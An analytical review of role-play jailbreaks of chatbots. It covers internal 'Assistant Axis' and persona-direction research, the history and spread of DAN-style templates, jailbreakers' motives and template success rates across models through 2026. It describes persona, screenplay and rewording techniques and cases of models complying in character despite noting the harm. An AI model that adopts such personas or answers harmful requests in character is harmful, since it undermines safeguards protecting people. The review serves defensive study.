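Much of this structure seems to exist before post-training, since the main dimensions were nearly identical in Gemma before and after it. Two models that had only been pre-trained also increasingly described themselves as therapists or consultants when the team pushed them towards the Assistant end. This supports the view of Marks and colleagues that post-training selects and refines a character the model could already play, though the support isn't fully independent because Jack Lindsey worked on both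 papers.

Lu and colleagues tested jailbreaks with 1,100 pairs of a persona and a harmful question from an existing dataset. In each pair, the system prompt described a person likely to comply, such as an eco-extremist. The models gave harmful answers to between 65.3% and 88.5% of the pairs, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received the questions alone.

Pushing the hidden states towards the Assistant end made harmful answers much less common. The model usually didn't refuse outright, but answered as a different kind of character. When asked how to disrupt businesses that damage the environment, Llama in the role of the eco-extremist suggested vandalism before the push. After it, Llama suggested boycotts and reporting violations to regulators.

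Across all the roles, distance from the Assistant in one reply correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with harmful answers in the next. Harmful answers were very rare near the Assistant end. But an angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, and the demon led to more harmful answers, so distance isn't harmful in itself. Leaving the Assistant character may make harmful answers possible, and the new character may then determine how likely they are.

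A persona can also weaken during a conversation. In one example, Qwen played an information broker who helps with insider trading. Questions about the broker's past moved Qwen further from the Assistant, while requests for ordinary explanations brought it back. After enough explanations, it refused a question about getting a fake passport in half the runs, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions. This might help explain why DAN's creators felt the model needed reminders to stay in character.

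Lu and colleagues also tried to hold the models near their default character, with a method they call activation capping. It sets a minimum position on the axis and corrects any hidden state that falls below it:

new state = old state + (minimum − position) × axis

If the minimum is 5 and a state is at 2, the software adds three units along the axis, while a state at 7 stays unchanged. The model can still play a consultant or a cheerful tutor, but the edit limits how far it can move towards the other end of the axis.

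The team capped eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, and performance did not drop on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The reduction is relative, so from a starting rate of 65.3% to 88.5%, a 60% cut would still leave 26% to 35% of answers harmful. The team chose the layers and the minimum based on results from these tests, which may make the method look a little better than it would on new prompts.

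*ContextEcho* (2026) gives another reason for caution, though it studied changes in Qwen 3 32B's manner over long coding sessions rather than jailbreaking. Pushing the model back along the Assistant Axis restored its internal position but not the measured manner of its replies, so a normal position on the axis doesn't guarantee normal behavior. This doesn't contradict the results from Lu's team, who found that capping needed several layers, because the *ContextEcho* experiment edited only one.

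Asking a model to write a burglary scene may affect it internally in much the same way as asking it to play a villain. *Many Are My Names* (2026) describes internal features that shift a model between assistant replies and narrative. Strengthening or weakening these features also moved the model along a direction between the Assistant and role-play personas, which suggests that the two distinctions rely partly on the same internal mechanisms.

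### Persona and refusal as separate directions

Experiments by Bosco and Srinivasan suggest that strengthening refusal and suppressing a persona achieve different things. We would expect them to achieve the same thing if a model that moves away from its Assistant character refused less simply because refusing is something the Assistant does.

Most of their tests used Falcon-Mamba-7B, a model with a different design from the transformers behind most chatbots. When a detector flagged a prompt as harmful, their software pushed the hidden states in the refusal direction while the model wrote its answer. This cut the success rate of a jailbreak that dictates the opening of the answer from 98.0% to 5.0%, and that of fictional framing from 87.0% to 16.5%. The rate for a DAN-style persona fell less, from 81.5% to 30.0%.

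With the push, 169 of the 200 answers to the persona prompts opened with something like a refusal, compared with 13 without it. But at least 28 of those 169 then shifted with a word such as "however" and began to comply. Bosco and Srinivasan suggest that the persona, which is still in the prompt, draws the text back towards compliance after the refusal has started. This complicates the account based on the start of the answer, because here the model began with a refusal and complied a few sentences later.

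They next calculated a persona direction, which is the average change that the role-play text makes to the hidden state of a harmful prompt. They tried suppressing it in Falcon-Mamba, and later in the transformer Mistral 7B with a stronger persona modelled on AIM. The success rates of the jailbreaks were:

| Edit to the hidden states | Falcon-Mamba, DAN-style persona | Mistral, AIM-style persona |
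|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 97.0% |
| Strengthen refusal | 38.0% | 77.0% |
| Suppress persona | 79.5% | 96.0% |
| Both | 17.5% | 5.0% |

The 38.0% is higher than the earlier 30.0% because this version edited a single layer. Suppressing the persona by itself did almost nothing to bring back the refusal. It helped only when the model was also being pushed to refuse.

How separate the persona and refusal directions are depends on where they are measured. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. In Mistral, the cosine between persona and refusal was close to 0 in the output of the attention heads. It was about 0.75 in the running total to which every layer adds its output, and the combined edit failed completely there. The positive value is surprising because it means the jailbreak text moved prompts towards refusal.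 This may be because the refusal direction comes from comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones, and a text about an amoral character may itself look harmful.

Against the DAN-style persona, the combined edit lowered Mistral's rate only from 86.0% to 51.0%, and it did not carry over to two models of other designs. These results are good evidence that a persona can do something besides weaken refusal, but they don't show that all models share a single persona direction.

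*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) offers a rival interpretation, in which the model complies because its persona has changed. A model instructed to be evil at first refused the role and answered none of the harmful requests. Pushing its hidden states along one direction brought out the evil voice and raised harmful compliance to 95%. The same push did not make the ordinary Assistant sound more evil, so the direction apparently strengthens whatever character is active. However, the push also led the Assistant to comply with 45% of the harmful requests, which would be surprising if compliance depended entirely on adopting the evil persona.

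### Reasoning that mentions the risk

Some newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning can include signs that they have registered a risk. In *Knowing-but-doing*, Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026) studied role-play jailbreaks of such models. Chowdhury and colleagues report that the models in that study complied even though their reasoning acknowledged safety risks. For example, a model might write that a question about locks could help a burglar, and then answer it in character.

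Qin's team connects this with moral disengagement, psychology's term for the ways people set aside their own standards, for instance by telling themselves they are only following orders. The colonel with an official assignment fits that description well. But a model is trained on many stories in which people reason like this, and it can reproduce the pattern without having a conscience.

A few hundred extra words of reasoning did little to protect Qwen3 14B against the four templates in the tests by Chowdhury and colleagues. The model gave harmful answers to 97.4% of AdvBench requests with its reasoning mode off and 91.6% with it on. On HarmBench the rates were 88.9% and 88.6%. Qwen3 14B is fairly small, and a model trained to reason about safety rules might do better.

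### Unsettled questions

The work of Zhao, Chowdhury and Qin and their colleagues all suggests that models can recognize a request as harmful and still answer it. That counts against the simplest form of mismatched generalization, in which the model fails to recognize a harmful request because role-play disguises it. A subtler form could still apply, because safety training may have connected recognition to refusal mainly in conversations that resemble ordinary assistant chats, leaving the connection weaker when the model is playing a colonel. Competing objectives would produce much the same internal pattern, in which the model still recognizes the harm but the instructions override refusal at the start of the answer. Models' confusion about which instructions have authority, which makes prompt injection possible, may be a related weakness.

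Researchers could test the two explanations by training a model to refuse harmful requests in a wide range of role-play, then trying unfamiliar templates. If the model still refused, the original problem was probably that refusal training had covered too little role-play. If it complied whenever the instructions were forceful enough, conflict between objectives would be the better explanation.

It is also unclear how the Assistant Axis relates to the fading signal of harm, because Lu and colleagues used different models and templates from Chowdhury and colleagues. Moving away from the Assistant may weaken the signal, or a template may cause both changes independently. The second possibility would fit the combined edits in Falcon-Mamba and Mistral, where neither edit could substitute for the other.

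None of these accounts can yet predict which requests a template will get a model to answer. Llama refused 13.3% of AdvBench requests with the historian template and 0.8% with the threat analyst template, and the internal scores describe that difference but don't explain it. The commercial chatbots on which DAN and the grandma prompt became famous are even harder to explain, because outside researchers can't examine their hidden states.

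## Who writes the templates and how they spread

DAN began in December 2022 as an experiment by Walker, a 22-year-old college student in electrical engineering who gave reporters only his first name. He had been reading a Reddit forum where people showed each other how to make ChatGPT behave strangely. Some had it imitate a computer terminal, and others were building "evil" versions of it, as Getahun reported in *Breaking ChatGPT* (2023). Walker spent about an hour and a half testing his own prompt, which he meant to be neutral, and posted it under the title "DAN is my new friend".

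He told The Washington Post that he wanted to see whether users could get around ChatGPT's restrictions, and to show that the restrictions weren't so strict. He also told Getahun that they were blocking some things they probably shouldn't have. So he wrote one prompt out of curiosity, a wish to prove a point and annoyance at over-refusal, which suggests that jailbreakers are hard to sort by motive.

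The post rose to the top of the forum but drew little attention elsewhere. Users posted DAN's answers, including one that put the singularity, when AI supposedly outgrows human control, at 11:11 a.m. on December 21, 2045. Within days, some users found that the prompt had stopped working and suspected that OpenAI had intervened. ChatGPT now refused questions about covid-19, for example, even when it was playing DAN. OpenAI declined to comment on DAN, but its technology chief, Mira Murati, had said that month that the company was updating ChatGPT's model every week. The users' suspicion was reasonable but hard to confirm from outside, because a chatbot's replies also vary by chance.

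Other users reworded the prompt until it worked again, which produced the numbered versions. David Blunk, who wrote version 3.0, told Getahun that there was a "fun side" to breaking the rules, especially for people in cybersecurity. Version 5.0 came from a user called SessionGloomy, who wanted to get past the filters and see how popular the post would be compared with those of other DAN makers. According to Vice, version 6.0 and a "Simple DAN" were out three days later, and OpenAI seemed to have added new filters by then.

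Vice, Insider and The Washington Post covered DAN in February 2023, soon after version 5.0 came out. In the prompts Shen and colleagues collected, DAN variants first appear outside their original Reddit forum on February 9, five days after version 5.0. The timing suggests the publicity helped DAN spread, but version 5.0 was also spreading by itself. The dates in the collection show when a template first appeared in the sources the team searched, which can be well after someone wrote it. The earliest DAN prompt in the collection dates from January 8, several weeks after Walker's post.

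### One-time posters and a few regulars

Most people who publish a jailbreak seem to publish only one. Shen and colleagues counted 7,308 accounts that posted prompts of any kind between December 2022 and December 2023. Of these, 803 posted a jailbreak, and 632 of those (78.7%) posted only one.

At the other extreme, 28 accounts kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days and shared nine each on average. These accounts were 3.5% of the total but contributed about 250 prompts, almost a fifth of the collection. The most active was a Discord account that shared 36 jailbreaks on three servers over 250 days. Its owner discussed strategy with other users and quickly moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

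Shen's team concludes that amateurs do most of the sharing, which is plausible. But one person may have accounts under different names on different platforms, or may post once and keep experimenting in private, so the 78.7% probably overstates how many people stopped after one attempt. The count also leaves out everyone who uses a template without posting one.

The early enthusiasts had very different jobs. Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 of them in December 2022 and January 2023 for *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023). Some worked for Microsoft or Google, and one did inventory at a cannabis farm. They had no agreed name for what they were doing. Suggestions ranged from "prompt engineering" to "alchemy" and "spellcasting", and one interviewee compared it to hacking at something with a machete.

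Many of the interviewees had built on other people's prompts and were careful to credit them. One, who had written a popular blog post full of examples, insisted that most of them came from others. However, Inie's team first approached the people most active in public discussions, then asked them to suggest more names. This method is good at finding people who share openly but will tend to miss those who keep their prompts to themselves.

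### From forums to prompt websites

Between December 2022 and August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied at least 62% of the jailbreaks in Shen's collection. From September 2023, more than 75% came from websites where users publish prompts of all kinds.

Templates typically appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites 23 days later on average. By late 2023, however, some families of templates existed only on a website. Shen and colleagues connect this with users starting to package a template with a chatbot as a ready-made service. The forums then served more for advertising. Someone who uses such a service may never read or improve the template.

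Part of the shift may be due to how the team chose its sources. It found its Discord servers through a public directory, and three of the six supplied no prompts after September 2023. Their members may have moved to the websites, or to other servers that the team wasn't watching.

Some Discord users tried to keep their templates off public sites. Templates from the community Shen labels "Anarchy" took 109 days to spread from Discord to websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. In the comments, users had asked each other not to repost them publicly, to avoid detection. A template that few people know about may last longer if providers watch public forums, though fewer people will be able to use or improve it.

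### Copying and selection

Few templates spread widely. About nine in ten of Shen's 131 communities contained fewer than nine prompts. These small communities averaged two accounts, two sources and 42 days between the first prompt and the last. The larger ones averaged 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days. Shen and colleagues think the difference reflects how well the templates work, because users repost effective ones and write variants of them, while templates that nobody takes up soon disappear.

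The way templates develop seems to resemble natural selection. Many people make small changes to existing templates and post the results. Other users try them, and in Shen's collection the comments under a post were often about whether the template worked. One website let visitors vote on this. Metz reported that its founder, the student Alex Albert, added jailbreaks from Reddit and other forums as well as his own. When a change to the model stops a popular template from working, people make variants of it, as they did with DAN.

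None of this requires much skill from any one person. Suppose an update defeats a template, and any one rewording has a 5% chance of reviving it. If 100 people each try a different rewording, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%. Everyone else can then copy a version that works. The numbers are invented, but they show how a crowd of mostly one-time posters could keep a template working for months.

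In a user study by Yu and colleagues, 41 of the participants in the "expert" groups (95.3%) imitated existing jailbreaks to some degree when they wrote their own. They often reused persona names such as DAN and AntiGPT.

The difference in lifetimes is weaker evidence for selection than it looks, because a group with more prompts will usually cover a longer period even if quality has nothing to do with it. If people post n prompts at random times within some period, the average time between the first and the last is

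average span = length of period × (n − 1) ÷ (n + 1)

Two prompts posted at random times over 300 days would be 100 days apart on average, while the first and last of 20 would be about 271 days apart. So chance alone could produce much of the difference between 42 and 208 days.

If selection favored effective templates, the widespread ones should work better. In Shen's tests on an early version of GPT-3.5, their average success rate was only about four percentage points higher than for templates from small communities. Selection for effectiveness seems to have been fairly weak, at least by the time the templates were collected.

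People may copy a template for other reasons. SessionGloomy was competing for popularity, and an outrageous answer makes a better post than a useful one. Users may also credit a newly added paragraph for a success when the old version would have worked on another try.

This might help explain why the templates became so long. Jailbreaks in the collection averaged 555 tokens, one and a half times as many as ordinary prompts. Their length peaked in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released new versions of ChatGPT, which suggests that users responded to updates by adding text. But the longer templates did not work significantly better than the shorter ones.

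Templates can fall out of use even when people keep rewriting them. The Basic community of DAN templates has no prompts from after October 2023. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's repeated changes eventually made them useless, though users may also have grown bored with DAN.

### What people type in real conversations

Published templates may differ considerably from what people type in private. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, examined more than 2.2 million conversations from public chatbot logs, a site for sharing chats and two events at a hacker conference. In a sample of about 104,000, they compared jailbreak attempts with ordinary conversations on 12 measures of complexity, including length, range of vocabulary, readability and how compressible the text was.

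With so many messages, even trivial differences are statistically significant, so the team looked at their size. It used a measure called Cliff's delta, which compares every jailbreak message with every ordinary one:

delta = share of pairs in which the jailbreak scores higher − share in which it scores lower

A delta of 0 means that neither jailbreaks nor ordinary messages tend to score higher. The average across 36 comparisons was 0.016. The largest difference was in length, where successful jailbreaks had a delta of 0.20, which means that if there were no ties, the jailbreak would be the longer message in 60% of pairs. The complexity of users' messages also hardly changed over time in the one set of logs that covered a long enough period.

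Creo and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks by ordinary users can get only so complex in practice, perhaps because of the limits of people's cognitive or linguistic abilities. They see this as evidence against an endless arms race, since providers can keep improving their defences while users stay at about the same level.

The main problem with this conclusion is how the study defined a jailbreak. The team classified conversations with software that scores how toxic a text is. If the user's messages were toxic, the conversation counted as an attempt, and if the chatbot's replies were toxic too, it counted as a success. Swearing at a chatbot over a broken spreadsheet could count as a failed jailbreak attempt, while the affectionate grandma prompt would probably count as ordinary conversation. The study is better evidence about hostile or obscene messages than about role-play templates.

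Even with a better definition, a lack of complexity would not show that users had reached the limit of their abilities. The grandma prompt is short and easy to read, and its author had no reason to complicate it while it worked. When users copy templates, complexity also stops reflecting effort or skill, because pasting a long template takes no more of either than pasting a short one.

Creo's results don't contradict Shen's finding that jailbreaks were longer than other prompts and peaked in length around updates. Shen's team studied prompts that people wrote for others to use, while most of the messages in Creo's data were probably written for a single conversation.

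### Why people do it

The jailbreakers who spoke to reporters mostly described jailbreaking as a game or complained about the chatbot. Albert compared getting an answer to unlocking the next level of a video game. ChatGPT would imitate Ernest Hemingway without a jailbreak, but Albert used jailbreaks because he thought the resulting imitations had more of Hemingway's concision. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, used one to make ChatGPT predict the winner of a college basketball tournament, which it had resisted doing. The creator of DAN 6.0 told Vice that he disliked ChatGPT's "sociopolitical biases" and wanted to show that people can always get around rules that restrict freedom. He also said that exposing failures would help programmers improve the chatbot.

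The people Inie's team interviewed were likewise driven by curiosity and fun, and to some extent by concern about the harm language models might do. All of them denied any wish to cause harm. The researchers acknowledge that interviewees were unlikely to tell them about illegal activity, and they define the practice they studied as non-malicious, so their interviews can't show how common malice is.

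*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a British survey, conducted in June and July 2024, of 906 adults who used chatbots at least weekly. About 28% of those who answered the question said they had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had at first refused. Most respondents had never met a refusal. Of the 338 who had met one and answered the follow-up question, 231 (about two-thirds) had tried to get past it.

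Those who had tried jailbreaking gave three main reasons: 129 wanted to explore the chatbot's limits, 121 wanted entertainment and 120 wanted specific information. Many chose more than one. Two people added other reasons, which both sound like annoyance at over-refusal. One was writing a book with a gory scene, and the other said the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request.

The survey counted any attempt to get past a refusal, even rewording the request, so it doesn't show that a quarter of users had tried anything like DAN. Its list of reasons did not include sexual content, harm or annoyance. Someone who wanted erotica could have chosen entertainment, and someone planning a fraud could have chosen specific information. The near-equal split is therefore weak evidence of how many people had harmless aims.

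Another way to study motives is to infer them from conversations. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *RICoTA*, used 609 dialogues that South Korean users had posted on a fan forum for Lee Luda, a chatbot with the character of a female college student. Human annotators had judged what each user was trying to do:

| Apparent purpose | Dialogues | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Casual conversation, no test | 300 | 49% |
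| Testing the technology | 109 | 18% |
| Getting reactions to social issues | 70 | 11% |
| Simulated dating, or "taming" the chatbot into sexual behavior | 59 | 10% |
| Hate speech or harassment | 51 | 8% |
| Extracting private information | 20 | 3% |

Sexual and abusive purposes are much more visible here than in the interviews, but Luda was a companion chatbot that became popular in early 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT came out. People may want different things from a simulated student than from a general assistant. Users also chose which chats to post, and fans presumably preferred funny or shocking ones.

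Purpose is also hard to infer from a transcript. The annotators agreed only moderately (Fleiss' kappa of 0.604), and GPT-4 matched their final label in just 38% of cases. It often classified conversations as tests when the annotators considered them casual.

The templates contain some evidence of sexual motives. In Shen's collection, "explicit" is among the most characteristic terms of a large community that first appeared in August 2023. The Star (2025), citing a *WIRED* investigation, described a Reddit forum as a hub for prompts that got Google's Gemini to change the clothing in photographs. One user posted a picture of a woman in a sari and asked others to put her in a bikini, and somebody replied with a deepfake. These prompts were for editing images, so they are weak evidence about role-play templates, but they show that jailbreaking can have a victim even when the people doing it treat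 it as entertainment.

Jailbreakers' motives include curiosity, play, annoyance, sexual interest and a wish to do harm, but nobody has reliably estimated how common each one is. People who want to hurt someone have more reason to hide their motive than people who jailbreak for enjoyment, so interviews and surveys will tend to make jailbreakers look more harmless than they are. Public posts over-represent whatever gets attention, so they may mislead in either direction.

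### Bans on forums and changes to platform rules

In December 2025 Reddit banned its largest jailbreaking forum, which had more than 229,000 users, as PiunikaWeb (2025) reported. It had about 13,500 when Shen and colleagues studied it in 2023. The ban notice cited Rule 8 of Reddit's content policy, which prohibits breaking the site or interfering with its normal use. The rule covers Reddit's own service and doesn't mention chatbots.

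The forum in The Star's report appears to be the same one. Reddit removed the request for the bikini picture and the deepfake after *WIRED* pointed them out, and a spokesperson said its rules prohibit intimate images made without consent. Reddit may have banned the forum because of the images, because of jailbreaking in general or for some other reason, so the ban is weak evidence that Reddit now forbids all discussion of jailbreaks.

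X changed its terms at about the same time. X's *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced that from January 15, 2026, users would be responsible for their prompts and outputs and would face new prohibitions on interfering with X's services. The summary doesn't mention jailbreaking, but according to PiunikaWeb, the full terms explicitly mention both jailbreaking and prompt injection, and users who break them could lose their accounts. The prohibition seems to be aimed mainly at people who jailbreak X's own chatbot, Grok. It is less clear whether it also covers someone who posts a template for another company's model.

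After the Reddit ban, PiunikaWeb reported that users were moving to Discord servers and decentralized platforms, but gave no numbers. If many did move to closed servers, new templates may spread more slowly, as the Anarchy templates did in 2023. Providers and researchers would also have more trouble finding new templates, and a fall in public posts would not necessarily mean people were sharing fewer jailbreaks.

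## How often the templates have worked

Templates shared in 2023 often worked on that year's chatbots, and the best worked almost every time. Shen and colleagues tested 55 templates, five from each of the 11 large communities in their collection, with the same 390 questions on 13 subjects that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. They asked each question five times per template, for a total of 107,250 tries per model. A try counted as a success only if the reply answered the question, so a reply that explained what a botnet is without saying how to build one was a failure.

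| Model | Plain question | Average template | Most effective template |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.410 | 0.685 | 0.998 |
| GPT-4 | 0.442 | 0.685 | 0.999 |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0.528 | 0.555 | 0.910 |
| ChatGLM | 0.597 | 0.681 | 0.973 |
| Vicuna | 0.477 | 0.656 | 0.950 |
| Dolly | 0.857 | 0.870 | 0.939 |

On GPT-3.5, 15 of the 55 templates had a success rate above 0.95, and five of those also passed 0.95 on GPT-4. People had written most of the templates for ChatGPT, and on PaLM 2 the average template raised the success rate by less than three percentage points. Dolly, an early open model from Databricks, answered most of the questions even without a template.

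The templates' effect varied widely by subject. Without a template, GPT-3.5 seldom answered questions about illegal activity, hate speech, malware, physical harm, fraud or violating privacy. Templates raised the average rate across those six subjects from 0.09 to 0.60. Across the other seven, which include legal opinions, financial advice and political lobbying, they raised it only from 0.69 to 0.76. The overall gain of 0.275 therefore understates the templates' effect on questions that GPT-3.5 would normally refuse.

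In a few subjects, the templates got fewer answers than the plain question did. GPT-3.5 answered 97% of the lobbying questions when Shen's team asked them directly and 90% inside a template. For financial advice, the rate fell from 80% to 75% on GPT-3.5 and from 91% to 65% on PaLM 2. A template can't raise the rate much when the model already answers nearly every question, but it can lower it. The team read the replies and mostly blamed badly designed templates, such as the one whose character considered campaign emails outside its purpose. Some templates may also have made an ordinary question look suspicious by surrounding it with talk of broken rules.

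### The drop in November 2023

Shen and colleagues repeated the test on later versions of GPT-3.5. The average success rate was 0.685 on the March 2023 version, 0.671 on the June version and 0.103 on the version OpenAI released on November 6. By the November version, the most effective template's rate had fallen from 0.998 to 0.477, and 39 of the 55 templates were below 0.1.

GPT-3.5 answered plain questions at nearly the same rate in March (0.410) and November (0.416), so OpenAI had not made it noticeably stricter about the questions themselves. By November, someone who asked plainly was about four times as likely to get an answer as someone who used an average template. The team also put harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 is, into the templates that had stopped working. GPT-3.5 refused those too, so the templates themselves were triggering the refusals, as in Salinas and Morstatter's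 tests of Developer Mode.

Shen's team suspected an undisclosed safeguard, but the results don't show whether OpenAI had retrained the model or put a filter in front of it. The team tested the versions OpenAI offers to developers, so people using the ChatGPT app may have noticed a change at a different time.

The new defense was sensitive to wording. When the team modestly changed the templates, the average success rate rose from 0.103 to between 0.27 and 0.39, depending on the method, and the rate for the most effective template rose from 0.477 to as much as 0.857. Rewording a template keeps the same request and the same trick, so a defense that detected either should have blocked the reworded version too. GPT-3.5, or a filter around it, was therefore probably recognizing familiar text.

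Less familiar templates also held up slightly better. In a sample of 129 from the small communities, the average success rate fell from 0.644 to 0.162, and three were still above 0.8. But the defense must have detected more than exact wording, because the average template from the large communities was slightly less successful than a plain question even after the changes.

Recognizing the text of a known template is still useful to a provider, since most people who use a template probably paste it unchanged. It doesn't stop people who write new templates, though, and it also blocks harmless questions asked through old ones. A model that recognized the request inside the template would avoid both problems, but the November version of GPT-3.5 showed little sign of having improved at this.

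### DAN and a screenplay on later models

Tseng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LJ-Bench*, put 630 questions about 76 types of crime to 16 models, the newest of them from early 2025. One of their jailbreaks was a DAN template. Another asked the chatbot to help a director research a television crime drama. Both also included a ban on refusal wording, so the results don't isolate the persona or the scenario. Gemini 1.5 Pro graded the replies from 1, for a refusal or nothing useful, to 5, for highly detailed and specific harmful information. The average scores for eight of the models were:

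| Model | Weights | Plain question | Screenplay | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Closed | 2.0 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 1.1 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| o1 | Closed | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Closed | 1.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Open | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek LLM 67B | Open | 1.2 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2 72B | Open | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

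DAN was once very effective on OpenAI's models, but it got almost no harmful information out of GPT-4o, while the screenplay prompt still got some. Unit 42 likewise found that stories worked far better than DAN on consumer chatbots in late 2024.

Gemini 1.5 Pro resisted most of the simple jailbreaks better than Gemini 1.0 did, but DAN worked better on it than on Gemini 1.0. One possible reason is that Google had less reason to train against DAN, since about nine in ten of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues found on FlowGPT named GPT-3.5 as their target.

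These averages don't measure how often a template worked. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini both averaged 2.5 with the screenplay, but the standard deviation was 1.4 for GPT-4o and 1.8 for GPT-4o mini. A model that scored only 1s and 5s would have a standard deviation of about 1.9 at that average, so GPT-4o mini seems mostly to have either refused or answered in full, while GPT-4o gave more partial answers.

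### Open and closed models

Open-weight models were not always easier to jailbreak than closed ones. Average DAN scores for the eight open-weight models that Tseng's team tested ranged from 1.3 for Gemma 2B to 4.4 for Mistral 7B, and the closed models covered almost the same range. Llama 3.1 8B resisted DAN better than Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models also differ in age, size and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of openness.

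Openness matters more after a template has been found to work. A company can update or withdraw a closed model. Google has since retired Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, and Tseng and colleagues had to use another grader for their last experiments. Nobody can update or withdraw the copies of Mistral 7B that people have already downloaded, so a template that works on one of those copies will keep working.

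The owner of a copy can also train it further, which may weaken its refusals even if nobody intends that. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on harmless material, such as school math problems and legal reasoning, and then tried five jailbreaks on it, including DAN and a role-play prompt. The jailbreaks usually failed, with average success rates between 6.8% and 12.4%, depending on the material and the training method. But with two common training methods, DAN's success rate on the math-trained model rose clearly as training went on.

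### Old templates as a test of new models

A low score against DAN is weak evidence that a model is hard to jailbreak. OpenAI's o1 averaged 1.0 with DAN, the lowest possible score. Tseng's team also used two automated methods, in which a second language model kept revising the prompt in response to o1's replies. With these, o1's average rose to 4.1 and 4.6.

Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern, averaging 1.7 with DAN but close to 4.5 with one of the automated methods, although a different model graded that test. The professional roles that Chowdhury and colleagues wrote for their study of hidden states also got Llama to answer most of the requests.

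DAN has been public since 2022, so companies have had plenty of time to train their models to refuse it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes regression tests, which check that jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing don't work on the new model. These tests are sensible, but passing them mostly shows that OpenAI has dealt with the jailbreaks it already knew about.

Some independent testers now use automated attacks instead of posted templates. For instance, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attacks and 7,826 harmful requests. Automated attacks are harder to withstand and give a better idea of what a determined attacker could do. They are less informative about what someone could do with a template pasted from a forum.

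### Results from the companies

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, in two ways. The first test used a fixed set of jailbreaks about biology, violence and cybersecurity, written by other models that OpenAI had instructed to jailbreak its earlier models. Half came from an attacker not used in Astra's training, to check that Astra had not just learned one attacker's habits. In the second test, attackers talked with Astra and adapted to its answers. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than its predecessors in both tests and calls it its most robust frontier model to date.

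In a separate account of Astra's safeguards, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of cybersecurity jailbreak requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Part of that improvement may come from the choice of prompts. OpenAI points out that earlier models were bound to do badly on its fixed set, because attackers had designed the prompts to beat them. A new model would probably do better on such a set even if different prompts could still beat it. If OpenAI chose the cybersecurity jailbreaks in the same way, the real improvement is smaller than the gap between 59% and 91.5%. This is less of a problem for the conversational test, because its attackers could adapt to each model.

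A refusal rate of 91.5% also leaves room for persistence. In the conversational test, OpenAI counts a model as successful at a budget of n attempts only if it avoids unsafe help in all n. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, the chance that the model would hold out through ten of them would be

0.915^10 ≈ 0.41

The same calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol's 59% gives about 0.5%. The calculation is only a rough guide because real attempts aren't independent, since some requests are much easier to get answered than others.

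OpenAI describes the fixed set by subject, not technique, so the results don't show how well Astra resists role-play. OpenAI also tested whether users can override instructions from OpenAI or a developer, which is closer to some of the old templates, and Astra withstood 99.99% of those attempts. This suggests that simply announcing that all previous instructions are void will now almost never work. A request for a burglary scene doesn't try to override anything, so the figure is weak evidence of how Astra handles requests framed as stories.

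A newer model can also resist jailbreaks less well than its predecessor. Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* quotes OpenAI's own results on StrongREJECT, a standard jailbreak test on which a higher score is safer. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.976, while its successor, GPT-5.2 Instant, scored 0.878. OpenAI acknowledged that the newer model did worse in some cases involving illicit requests.

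Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model responds to prompts related to its usage policy about as well as earlier Claude models, and tends to raise concerns about a request's purpose earlier in the conversation. Raising concerns earlier could help when a user builds up a story over several messages, but neither finding measures how often jailbreaks succeed.

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) lists susceptibility to jailbreaks among the persistent weaknesses of recent models. This is a general remark about the field and doesn't show how often a role-play template would work on Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

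People sometimes disagree about whether a jailbreak has happened. Shortly after Fable 5's release, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with a prompt, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The two sides in such a dispute may agree on what the model wrote but disagree on whether it was supposed to refuse. Outsiders have to guess which requests the provider wanted the chatbot to refuse. The provider knows, but has an interest in denying that its safeguards failed.

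### Products and bare models

OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on Astra without the classifiers that protect the product, so a jailbreak that succeeds in such a test may still fail in ChatGPT.

Tseng's team tested Gemini 1.0 with a filter at two settings. DAN averaged 2.6 when the filter blocked only replies with a high probability of being unsafe, and 2.2 when it also blocked those with a medium probability. The screenplay's average fell from 2.4 to 1.9. The average for plain questions fell less, from 1.7 to 1.5.

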